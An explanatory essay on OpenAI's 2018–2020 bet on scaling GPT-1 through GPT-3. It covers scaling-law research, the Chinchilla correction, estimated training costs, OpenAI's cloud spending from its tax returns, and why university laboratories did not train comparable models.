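# OpenAI's bet on scaling the GPT models, 2018–2020, and why university laboratories did not make it

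## The three GPT models and what the bet consisted of

GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, built them between 2018 and 2020, and chatbots such as ChatGPT were later developed from this line of models. The three share nearly the same design and differ mainly in size. GPT-3 has about 1,500 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as GPT-1, and training it took roughly 3,800 times as much calculation. When GPT-3 appeared, the largest earlier model of its type was Microsoft's, which was a tenth of its size. No university laboratory had trained a model close to GPT-3's size, although the design was public and university researchers had worked on language for decades.

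### How a language model learns

Pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, starts from a large body of general text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and feeds them to the model in long stretches. At each position, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The train leaves at half past", a good model puts most of the probability on a handful of numbers and almost none on "elephant". The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training can change, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. The whole process, from random parameters to finished model, is called a training run.

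The training text needs no human labels because it already contains the answers the model learns to predict. In its 2018 post on GPT-1, OpenAI gave this as a reason to expect the method to keep benefiting from faster machines and more raw text.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer: 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one hundredth, zero if the model was certain. The average over many tokens is the model's loss,

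L = −(1/n) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th of n tokens. Lower is better.

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on the website Gwern.net, describes how learning to guess words well might lead to something useful. A model first learns letter frequencies and spacing, then spelling, then which words tend to occur together, then grammar. Much later, it learns to get pronouns right over long distances and to stop describing a character as alive ten sentences after the death. These later lessons barely reduce the average loss. By the essay's estimate, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit being another unit of loss), yet any reader would notice the difference. A small fall in loss can therefore go with a large gain in what a model can do. The essay acknowledges that this reasoning had never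 seemed convincing on its own, because nothing in it guaranteed that a model of affordable size would get that far.

Engineers measure the work of training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Each token requires about six FLOP per parameter, two (a multiplication and an addition) to make the prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters, usually rounded to 175 billion, and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. For numbers this large, researchers often use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine doing 10^15 operations a second for one day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days and GPT-1 a little under one. "Compute" is the general word for both this calculation and the machines that do it.

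All three models are Transformers, a design that Google researchers published in June 2017. Earlier language programs mostly worked through a sentence one position at a time, and each step depended on the one before. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) replaced this with attention, a calculation that sets how much weight each token gives to every other token and can run for all positions at once. Training could then make full use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. The paper's larger translation model took only 3.5 days to train on eight GPUs, the graphics chips used for most AI training.

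### The events in order

- **June 2018.** GPT-1, 117 million parameters. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, showed that a single model, pre-trained on some 7,000 unpublished books, could beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 language tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.
- **February 2019.** GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters. It could write coherent text for a page or more and, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), make a rudimentary job of translation, summary and question answering with no training specific to those tasks.
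- **March 2019.** OpenAI, until then a nonprofit, set up a "capped-profit" company to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board kept control, and OpenAI (2019) limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in.
- **July 2019.** Microsoft invested $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud computing, as OpenAI (2019) announced.
- **January 2020.** Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published formulas that forecast a model's loss from its size, its data and its compute.
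- **May 2020.** GPT-3, 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that it could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

The parameter count for GPT-1 comes from *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The researchers trained GPT-2 in four sizes, the smallest equivalent to the original GPT. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the smallest scored 46% and the largest 63%. GPT-3 later scored 76% on the same test, and 86% when given worked examples first.

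Those worked examples set GPT-3 apart. A user types several English sentences, each with its French translation, then one more English sentence, and GPT-3 continues with the French without any change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues typically gave it 10 to 100 examples, whereas fine-tuning takes thousands or hundreds of thousands for each new task. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability as mostly absent in GPT-2.

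Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 cannot show how much of the improvement came from size alone, because the training text had also grown and become more varied. But Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. Averaged over 42 tests, accuracy rose with size, and it rose faster when the models were given examples. The gains were uneven. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 29.9% correctly when given examples, while a fine-tuned model with 11 billion parameters answered 36.6% correctly. GPT-3 also did badly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

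### The belief, the stake, the authority and the payoff

*The Scaling Hypothesis* also uses the word "bet", and compares OpenAI to a startup that thinks it knows an important truth others have missed. The bet had several parts, and a rival could have lacked any one of them.

OpenAI's researchers believed early on, in some form, that a larger model of the same design would be much better. In the GPT-1 post, OpenAI saw significant room for improvement through "the well-validated approach of more compute and data", and it repeated the expectation eight months later in the GPT-2 announcement. By January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues could state it more firmly: "We expect that larger language models will perform better."

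The bet combined two claims. The first was that loss would keep falling as models grew. There was good evidence for this, but only from models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3 was to be more than 100 times larger. The second was that lower loss would bring useful abilities. This was closer to a guess. Brown and colleagues call it "plausible" that learning from examples would improve with scale, and present GPT-3 as the test. Even a sympathetic observer could doubt the outcome. *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports its writer's earlier impression, from other companies' large models, that the gains were already tailing off and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further.

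OpenAI bet money, machines and people's time. It expected to spend billions of dollars over the following years, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference in October 2019 that it would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI will need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised*). It trained GPT-3 on part of a cluster that Microsoft supplied. The team had tried to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in the tests, but a bug left some of them in. Brown and colleagues write that the cost of training made it unfeasible to start again, so they estimated the effect of the remaining passages afterwards.

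The GPT-1 paper has four authors, the GPT-2 paper six and the GPT-3 paper 31. Six of the 31 worked on getting OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models efficiently, and others built the training software, prepared the text or studied possible misuse. In March 2019, fourteen months before the GPT-3 paper, the whole company employed about 100 people. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant at a workshop on GPT-3 compared the effort to a large particle accelerator experiment, because so many kinds of specialist have to work together.

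The bet also required authority, which is easier to overlook. Machines that spend weeks on one training run are not available for anything else, so somebody must be able to tell the other projects to wait. OpenAI had other projects. In March 2019 it listed robotics and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) alongside language as the fields of its breakthroughs. It also had senior people who believed in scaling. Brown and colleagues credit Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a member of its board, as an early advocate of scaling up this type of model.

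A university laboratory here means a research group led by a professor, paid for by grants and staffed mostly by doctoral students. The term does not cover a whole university or a national computing centre, which have different powers. The professor may share Sutskever's belief, but the department's other computers are funded by colleagues' grants, and no one in the department can normally order thirty researchers to drop their own work for a year.

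OpenAI stood to gain both scientifically, from a model with new abilities, and commercially. It said in July 2019 that it planned to cover its costs by licensing some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner. A success would also attract money for the next, larger model. A group that depended on grants and publications mostly could not benefit in these commercial ways.

This description fits GPT-3 much better than GPT-1. GPT-1 took a month to train on a single machine with eight GPUs, which OpenAI called commodity hardware. In May 2019 OpenAI judged that many others could already produce a model like the second-smallest GPT-2, and when it released the largest version later that year, it noted that still larger language models had come out since August. We therefore can't assume that OpenAI staked everything on language from 2018, or that universities were shut out from the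 start. Both claims need to be checked for each model, since the answers may differ.

### Four explanations

One possible explanation for why OpenAI, and not a university laboratory, trained GPT-3 is that a company can go years without a publishable result, while doctoral students need papers and laboratories need to renew their grants. If that difference was decisive, OpenAI should have gone through a long period with little to show for its work.

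The more obvious explanation is money, since the training run was expensive and universities could not pay for it. But money does not easily explain why OpenAI made the bet before Google, which had more money and more machines and had invented the Transformer. Another explanation is timing. The Transformer dates from 2017, and an attempt a few years earlier would have had a worse design and slower chips. On this view, OpenAI was lucky in its timing, and someone else would soon have done the same.

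The fourth explanation is the authority to concentrate compute, meaning to commit a large share of one organisation's machines to one project. It could explain why neither the universities nor Google made the bet, if both had talented people and plenty of hardware but divided it among many groups with their own plans. It does not exclude the other explanations, because this authority is of little use to an organisation without enough resources to concentrate.

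Safety researchers care why universities did not make the bet because some of their experiments need models close to the largest of the day, which hardly anyone outside the AI companies can train. Bigger grants would help if universities lacked only money, but not if they lacked the authority to pool machines behind one project and the money was spread over a hundred laboratories.

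## How small experiments forecast the gains from larger models

In 2017 the case for larger language models rested on a few encouraging results. By January 2020 OpenAI had formulas, fitted to small models, for estimating how much larger models would improve, and four months later GPT-3's loss was close to the trend. OpenAI was not the first to run such experiments, and university researchers ran them too.

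### Early signs, 2017 to 2019

In April 2017, two months before the Transformer paper, OpenAI researchers trained a model to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. They found that one of the numbers the model computed as it read tracked whether the review was favourable, although nobody had labelled the reviews. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that a simple classifier built on the model's internal numbers judged sentences from film reviews correctly 91.8% of the time, against a previous best of 90.2%. It could match older systems with 30 to 100 times fewer labelled examples. The accompanying paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), ties the discovery to "sufficient amounts of capacity, training data, and compute time". With only one model, the experiment showed that learning to predict text can teach a model something useful,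 but could not show how fast the benefit grows with size.

Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, measured growth that December. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, took leading designs from four fields (translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition) and trained them on larger and larger pieces of a training set, each about twice the size of the last. For each piece they searched for the model size that did best. In all four fields the error followed a power law,

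error = a × m^β,

where m is the amount of training data, a is a constant and β is a negative exponent. Under a power law, doubling the data always cuts the error by the same percentage, whatever the starting point. On a graph with logarithmic axes the points fall on a straight line, which is easy to extend.

For language models the line was shallow. With words as the unit of text, β was about −0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by 4.4%, and halving the loss would have taken nearly 40,000 times as much data. Existing theory mostly predicted far steeper exponents of −0.5 or −1, so researchers could find the slope only by experiment. Hestness and colleagues used roughly 50 years of GPU time on their experiments. They also found that a better network design lowered the whole line without making it steeper. They suggested using such curves to estimate how much compute a target accuracy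 would need, which is close to what OpenAI later did. But their networks were not Transformers, and their language results stopped well short of the sizes at which GPT-2 and GPT-3 became interesting.

GPT-1 added evidence on whether better prediction leads to better performance on other tasks. It set records on 9 of 12 tasks after fine-tuning, but OpenAI also tested it on some tasks without fine-tuning. To classify a film review, the researchers added the word "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. This method was about 80% accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steadily as the model got better at predicting text. The scores were often still poor, and on one set of questions GPT-1 did worse than a crude word-matching method.

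GPT-2 let OpenAI compare model sizes directly. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners (GPT-2)*, an online summary of the paper, lists four models of 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The GPT-2 team reported that performance on tasks the model had never trained for rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its size. Even the largest model had not learned all it could from its training text. These results were encouraging, but four models spanning a factor of 13 in size are weak evidence of how a model another hundred times larger would perform.

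### A forecast from university researchers

In September 2019 a group led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a method for forecasting a large model's error from small ones. Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, varied model size and data together. For each of three language datasets they trained models of seven sizes on six amounts of text. They did much the same with six collections of images. Apart from a correction for models so small that they only guess, their formula was

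error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c,

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters, and c is a floor that neither can remove. The sum explains a pattern that anyone who trains models runs into. If the model is too small, the middle term stays large and extra data soon stops helping. If the data is too scarce, a larger model stops helping.

The researchers then tested whether the formula could predict the results of larger runs. They fitted it only to small runs, with at most a sixteenth of the full model's parameters and an eighth of the data. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the predictions were off by 4.5% on average. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the average error was 0.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

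Fellowships and research grants paid for at least part of this work, so a university group could evidently do it. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote down the equation for dividing a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data, a split that OpenAI would get wrong four months later. But their largest language model had 41 million parameters, about a third of GPT-1's count. They had shown that small runs can forecast runs 16 times larger, but finding out whether the same curve continued past a billion parameters required training models of about that size.

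### The scaling laws of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The parameter counts exclude the table that converts tokens into numbers, because the trends are cleaner without it. Most runs processed about 131 billion tokens, repeating text where necessary. Training the largest model on that many tokens takes about 14 petaflop/s-days of computation, roughly 1/270 of what GPT-3 later took. Kaplan was affiliated with both Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, according to the paper, and his nine coauthors were all at OpenAI.

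The researchers first checked whether a model's shape mattered. They compared deep, narrow networks with shallow, wide ones that had the same number of parameters, and the loss changed by only a few percent. A network with six very wide layers reached a loss within 3% of that of the 48-layer design OpenAI had used for GPT-2. This made forecasting practical, because the loss of a model a hundred times larger could be predicted mostly from its size, without guessing the right shape.

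They then measured how loss depended on parameters, data and compute, each time making sure that the other two were not holding the model back. All three relationships were power laws:

| Quantity | Fitted formula for loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 | 16% lower |
| Training tokens, D | (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 | 20% lower |
| Compute, C, in petaflop/s-days | (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 | 11% lower |

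The compute formula assumes that engineers choose the best model size for each budget. It held over eight orders of magnitude, the parameter formula over six and the data formula over two. The models learned from one collection of web text, but their loss on books and Wikipedia articles fell in parallel with their loss on that text, so they were not just learning its quirks.

Under the compute formula, multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, which is the 11% reduction in the table. GPT-3 used about 3,800 times as much compute as GPT-1, so the formula predicts that its loss would be 3,800^−0.050, or 0.66, times as large, a reduction of about a third. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Returns diminish steeply, but under the formula more compute always lowers the loss.

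GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2's 1.5 billion. Since 117^−0.076 is 0.70, the loss should fall by 30%, from 2.30 to 1.60. The probability a model typically gives to the correct next token would then rise from about one in ten to one in five.

The 30% is optimistic for GPT-3, however, because the parameter formula describes models trained on ample text until they have almost stopped improving, and OpenAI stopped training GPT-3 well before that point. The compute formula is the better guide, and it gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, though the exact figure depends on the training text and how the software splits it into tokens.

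Kaplan and colleagues also used their results to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text. Compute grows with both parameters and tokens, so a larger model must train on less text to stay within the same budget. They concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into size, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." With ten times the compute, the model should be about five times larger and train on only about twice as much text.

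This seems to contradict the table, where data has the larger exponent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains the apparent contradiction by noting that a larger model also learns more from each token. It reaches a given loss with fewer tokens and fewer training steps, so it seemed efficient to make the model very large and stop training early. OpenAI applied this idea to the GPT-3 family. Brown and colleagues note that their 3-billion-parameter version took about as much compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model almost ten times smaller.

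"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" acknowledged that it had no theory to explain its formulas, which made it hard to know when to trust them. The formulas also had to fail eventually, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can bring the loss to zero. If data grew as slowly with compute as the paper recommended, the compute formula would at some point predict a lower loss than the data formula allowed. The paper used this contradiction to estimate that the formulas would fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction. It described this point as still many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, fell inside the uncertain range. Anyone at OpenAI who took the estimate seriously had reason to think that the loss might stop following the trend during GPT-3's training.

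### How GPT-3's loss compared with the trend

Besides the eight main GPT-3 models, Brown and colleagues trained six much smaller ones, the smallest with 100,000 parameters, and plotted the loss of all fourteen against compute. The earlier power law continued for two more orders of magnitude of compute "with only small deviations from the predicted curve".

OpenAI also tested GPT-3 on the Penn Tree Bank, a collection of text that predates the modern web and was therefore unlikely to be in the training data. The usual measure is perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is choosing. GPT-2 had held the record for models with no training on the collection, at 35.8, and GPT-3 lowered it to 20.5. That is a fall in loss of about 16%, clearly less than the 30% forecast from the parameter formula. A model whose training stopped early should fall somewhat short of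 the forecast, and the text was also of a different kind. The result therefore supports the direction of the forecast more than its exact size.

OpenAI relied on the method again for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), engineers fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, some of which used 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. Shortly after the main run started, they forecast its final loss with high accuracy, using none of its results. The constant c is a floor on the loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues had included a similar floor in 2019, but the 2020 power laws lacked one.

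The forecasts were useful to OpenAI because a large training run is too expensive to repeat. With a forecast, engineers know in advance roughly what loss to expect, and if the actual loss drifts above the curve, something is probably wrong with the training. The Baidu researchers had used their own curves this way. When the losses of their larger language models began to depart from the predicted line, they adjusted the training settings and closed much of the gap.

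### The mistake about model size and data

The advice about dividing the budget was wrong, although the trend was right. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's sister laboratory in London, revisited the question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each, giving every model as many tokens as the budget allowed. Very small models used the budget poorly because they lacked the capacity to benefit from so much text, and very large ones because they were trained on too little. At each budget, the loss plotted against model size formed a U-shaped curve, with the best model at the lowest point. The best model size grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.49, and the best amount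 of data to compute raised to the power 0.51. The other two methods gave similar results. Kaplan and colleagues had found exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data.

So the model and its training text should grow at about the same rate, which in practice meant about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter. By one of the DeepMind estimates, a model of its size should have been trained on 3.7 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, the computation used to train GPT-3 would have suited a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

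Hoffmann and colleagues trace much of the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers normally lower it during a run so that the model settles towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for all their models and had taken the losses for shorter training from partway through. A model measured at that stage has not settled, so its loss is higher than if its schedule had been set to end there. This distortion was greatest for the shortest training, so Kaplan and colleagues underestimated the best model size for small budgets and overestimated how quickly it grew as budgets increased.

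The second cause was the small scale of the experiments. Many of the OpenAI runs had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the relationship between compute and the best model size curves slightly. A straight line fitted to the small models therefore gives the wrong model size when extended to larger amounts of compute. The same technique got the loss nearly right, so it was more reliable for predicting loss than for choosing model size.

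To test their conclusion, the DeepMind researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as for their earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, and it was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

How much did the mistake cost GPT-3? The DeepMind fit allows an estimate. It has the same basic form as the one from MIT:

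L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

The formula gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3's parameters and tokens, and 1.96 for the same compute at 20 tokens per parameter, which is only 2% lower. (These losses refer to DeepMind's text and tokens, so they can't be compared with the 1.76 above.) But returns diminish so steeply that reducing loss by 2% takes a lot of compute. A well-balanced model could have matched GPT-3 with about 40% of its compute. These numbers are approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit from a partial reconstruction of the data, and re-examined its constants and very narrow confidence intervals.

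The bet still succeeded because OpenAI was right about the most important point, that more compute would lower the loss. Both sets of results supported this. The loss also changes little near the best model size, so a model can be considerably too large without doing much worse. And OpenAI made GPT-3 smaller than its own formulas implied. For that compute budget they gave at least 300 billion parameters, so at 175 billion the model was less oversized for its training data than it might have been.

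For nearly two years, the other leading laboratories followed OpenAI in building larger models and, like OpenAI, did not realize that they were training them on too little data for their size. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, had 178 billion parameters, Gopher had 280 billion, and a joint model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion. Each was trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer. Because its competitors made the same mistake, OpenAI kept its lead even though its training was inefficient.

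The correction would have helped a university less than it seems, because forty percent of GPT-3's training compute is still about 1,400 petaflop/s-days, some 1,500 times what GPT-1 needed.

### What the loss could not tell them

None of these formulas forecast what a model would be able to do. A loss of 1.76 does not show whether a model can add three-digit numbers or write a convincing news article, both of which GPT-3 turned out to do to a useful degree. Kaplan and colleagues had warned of this gap. They compared the smooth improvement in loss to smooth economic growth, which gives no clue to the particular inventions behind it, and said the link between loss and useful tasks still needed investigation.

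Small models can be misleading on this point. Brown and colleagues found that worked examples helped GPT-3 on the last-word test but lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. A researcher with access only to the small model would reasonably have concluded that examples lower accuracy.

Other abilities grew more steadily. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose smoothly with model size, and GPT-3 reached 71.2% when its prompt included examples. The best fine-tuned system, which could look up documents, scored 68.0%. But on RACE, a reading test taken from school exams, GPT-3 scored only 58.1% on the middle-school questions and 46.8% on the high-school ones. GPT-1 had scored 59.0% on RACE two years earlier, with a tiny fraction of the parameters, because OpenAI had fine-tuned it for the task. Researchers could not have predicted either result from the smooth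 fall in loss.

Chinchilla and Gopher make a cleaner comparison because they used the same compute and mostly the same design. Their losses should differ by about 3% according to the DeepMind formula. But Chinchilla averaged 67.6% on exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher, and it led by almost 11 points on a second collection of varied tasks. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. The 2% that GPT-3 lost through its poor balance of size and data may therefore have mattered more to users than it sounds.

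People who forecast abilities directly were also wrong. In 2021, 73 experienced forecasters estimated how well the best model would do on the same exam questions, and on average they predicted a score of 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla passed that score in March 2022, fifteen months early.

Standard tests may not detect important changes in a larger model. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that nothing in GPT-3's benchmark scores would have led a reader to expect that it could write poems, jokes and mostly working computer code. People discovered these abilities by using the model. Three years after GPT-3, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave a precise forecast for loss but claimed to predict only "some aspects" of the model's performance from small runs.

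## What each model cost and how much of OpenAI's computing it used

Nobody could forecast what a larger model would be able to do, so OpenAI had to train each one to find out. At rental prices, the final training run cost several thousand dollars for GPT-1 and about $43,000 for GPT-2, when OpenAI was spending about $30 million a year on cloud computing. GPT-3 cost roughly a hundred times as much as GPT-2. OpenAI's papers on the three models give no dollar figures, so these training costs depend on assumptions about chips and prices.

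### GPT-1: one machine for a month

For GPT-1, OpenAI did publish the calculation behind its compute figure. It multiplied 8 GPUs by 30 days, by 12 trillion operations a second for each GPU at full speed, and by 0.33 for utilization, the fraction of full speed that a chip achieves in real training. The answer was 0.96 petaflop/s-days, or 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP. (The post calls the GPUs P600s, but the speed is that of Nvidia's P6000, a much faster card.)

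By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP is enough to train a model with 117 million parameters on about 118 billion tokens. The training text was about 5 gigabytes, or a little over a billion tokens if a token averages four characters. GPT-1 must therefore have gone through the same books roughly a hundred times, which matches the 100 passes reported in the GPT-1 paper.

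Eight GPUs running for 30 days use 5,760 GPU-hours, which would cost about $8,600 at $1.50 an hour, the price in the best-known estimate for GPT-3. A laboratory that already owned the machine would have paid for little more than electricity. OpenAI still listed "an expensive pre-training step" among the drawbacks of its method, because many earlier language systems had trained on a single GPU. It added that the expense came only once, since other people could download the finished model.

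### GPT-2: a week on Google's chips

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who was working elsewhere when it trained GPT-2, estimated that the training cost about $43,000. His estimate, quoted in Willison (2026), is based on 32 TPU v3 chips, Google's processors for neural networks, running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each.

32 × 168 × $8 = $43,008

This is a list price, and OpenAI may have paid less. It also covers only the largest of the four GPT-2 models.

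Karpathy's estimate does not include a FLOP count, but a rough one can be calculated from the hardware. A TPU v3 chip can do about 123 trillion operations a second at full speed. If utilization was again 0.33, 32 chips would have done about 9 petaflop/s-days of work in a week. But Google rented out TPU v3s by the four-chip board, at $8 an hour per board. If the 32 units were boards, the total was about 36 petaflop/s-days.

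The second reading fits the price better. It implies about $1,200 per petaflop/s-day, close to the figure for GPT-3 below, whereas the first implies $4,700. The estimate of 36 petaflop/s-days could still easily be two or three times too high, since the largest model in OpenAI's scaling experiments was the same size as GPT-2 and needed about 14.

### GPT-3: about 355 GPU-years

With GPT-3 the compute is well established, at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, and the price is the uncertain part. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, made the estimate that people repeat most often, $4.6 million. It assumed that OpenAI used V100s, Nvidia's main data-centre GPU of the time, and that each did 28 trillion operations a second. Then

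3.14 × 10^23 / (28 × 10^12) = 1.12 × 10^10 seconds,

which is 355 years on one GPU, or 3.1 million GPU-hours. Lambda priced each hour at $1.50.

Both of its assumptions are open to question. One may make the estimate too high and the other too low. A V100's circuits for this kind of arithmetic can perform up to 125 trillion operations a second, so 28 trillion is only 22% of their peak. At the 33% that OpenAI achieved with GPT-1, the cost drops to $3.2 million. But $1.50 was the lowest price Lambda could find for a customer who committed to three years. At twice that price and 28 trillion operations a second, the cost is $9.3 million. The estimate is therefore better given as a range of $3 million to $9 million.

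OpenAI didn't rent its GPUs this way. Microsoft, which was also an investor, supplied the cluster, so what OpenAI paid may have had little to do with market prices. The estimates are most useful as a guide to what an outsider would have had to pay.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Petaflop/s-days | Compute relative to the model before | Cost at rental prices | Cost relative to the model before |
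|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 8.3 × 10^19 | 0.96 | – | about $8,600 | – |
| GPT-2 | about 3 × 10^21 | about 36 | about 38 times | about $43,000 | 5 times |
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | about 100 times | about $4.6 million | about 107 times |

If the lower estimate for GPT-2 is right, GPT-2 used only about 10 times as much compute as GPT-1, and GPT-3 used 400 times as much as GPT-2.

According to the table, GPT-2 used 38 times as much compute as GPT-1 but cost only five times as much, because a TPU did far more work per dollar than the workstation cards used for GPT-1. The next step brought no similar saving, so anyone at OpenAI who proposed another hundredfold increase in compute in 2019 was also proposing to spend about a hundred times as much.

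### The cloud bill of 2018

The first two sums were small beside the rest of OpenAI's computing costs, which appear in its Form 990s, the public annual returns that tax-exempt organizations in the United States must file. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, an online copy of the 2018 return, lists $30,574,302 for cloud computing out of total expenses of $51,549,009. Siviq's copy of the 2016 return lists $2,329,935 for cloud computing. The figure usually given for 2017 is $7.9 million, which is consistent with the 2018 return's total of $12.9 million for all of the previous year's expenses other than pay.

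| Year | Cloud computing | Pay and benefits | Total expenses | Cloud share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $2.3 million | $7.1 million | $11.2 million | 21% |
| 2017 | about $7.9 million | $15.8 million | $28.7 million | 28% |
| 2018 | $30.6 million | $15.4 million | $51.5 million | 59% |

OpenAI was already betting heavily on computing in 2018, the year of GPT-1. In 2016 it had spent three times as much on staff as on cloud computing. By 2018 it was spending twice as much on cloud computing as on staff, and total staff pay had fallen slightly. Cloud computing accounted for nearly all of the increase in OpenAI's expenses between 2017 and 2018. Its 2018 tax return listed 113 employees, so it spent about $270,000 on cloud computing per employee.

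Very little of that compute went into the final GPT runs. The $43,000 for GPT-2 is 0.14% of the 2018 cloud bill, and the $8,600 for GPT-1 is 0.03%. (OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, so the run may not belong to 2018, but this hardly matters for a comparison of scale.) The language researchers also ran unpublished experiments, which could have cost many times more than the final runs. But even if the whole GPT-2 project used 50 times the compute of its final run, it would have taken only 7% of the year's bill. To take half the bill, language research would have had to use as much compute as about 350 full GPT-2 runs.

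OpenAI's return for 2018 does not show which projects the rest of the bill paid for, but it describes two technical achievements from that year, both of which used reinforcement learning: a robot hand that learned to handle objects with great dexterity, and a program that beat a team of very strong players at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. The return also mentions OpenAI's Charter, its programmes for fellows and scholars, and the testimony of two staff members before Congress. It does not mention GPT-1, which OpenAI had released in June 2018. The importance of the work was already known when OpenAI signed the return on 15 November 2019, because GPT-2 had made news around the world nine months earlier.

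The Dota 2 project used far more computing than GPT-1. For several weeks in the summer of 2018, it ran on 128,000 ordinary processor cores and 256 GPUs rented from Google. At an assumed price of one cent per core per hour, the ordinary processors alone would have cost about $31,000 a day, so a day and a half would have cost as much as GPT-2's final run. Four weeks at that rate comes to less than $900,000, so the rest of the $30.6 million must have been spent on other months of the project or on other work.

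OpenAI's largest known experiments in 2018 were in games and robotics, so it was not concentrating its computing on language that year.

### After the accounts moved

The filings are much less useful for the following years, because OpenAI moved its research into the capped-profit company, OpenAI LP, whose accounts they do not include. According to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019.

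OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 shows the change. The nonprofit had 11 employees that year, and it reported its research achievements as the work of a company it controlled. Its own programme expenses were $10.9 million, of which $10.25 million was grants. The remaining $0.6 million could not have paid for GPT-3 at any of the prices above.

The 2020 return shows a change in OpenAI's priorities. OpenAI lists GPT-3 first among the year's achievements and no longer mentions the robot hand or Dota 2. After GPT-3 come Image GPT (which applied the same method to the pixels of pictures), a program that generated music, and a set of tools for looking inside neural networks. OpenAI also describes the service through which outside developers could use GPT-3 in their own products.

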